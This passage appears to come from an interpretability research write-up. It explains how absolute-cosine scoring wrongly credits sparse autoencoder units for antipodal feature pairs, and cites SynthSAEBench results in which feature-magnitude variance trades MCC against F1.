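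All five cases in the rerun have the same cause. The small network had stored some features as pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the SAE used one unit for each pair. That unit responds to one feature but never to the other, because it can't output negative numbers. Its absolute cosine with each feature is still close to 1. A signed cosine would have rejected all five matches, so the audit exposes a flaw in the scoring rule. The MCC in *SynthSAEBench* and the recovery score of the Linear Representation Bench also use absolute cosines, but their features contain no opposite pairs, so the effect there should be small.

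*SynthSAEBench* gives better evidence that an SAE can learn a feature's direction accurately but misidentify when the feature is active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied how much each feature's strength fluctuates between data points. As the fluctuations grew, every kind of SAE learned more accurate directions (higher MCC) but became worse at detecting which features a data point contained (lower F1). Strong activations make a feature's direction easier to find, while weak ones become hard to distinguish from cross-talk.
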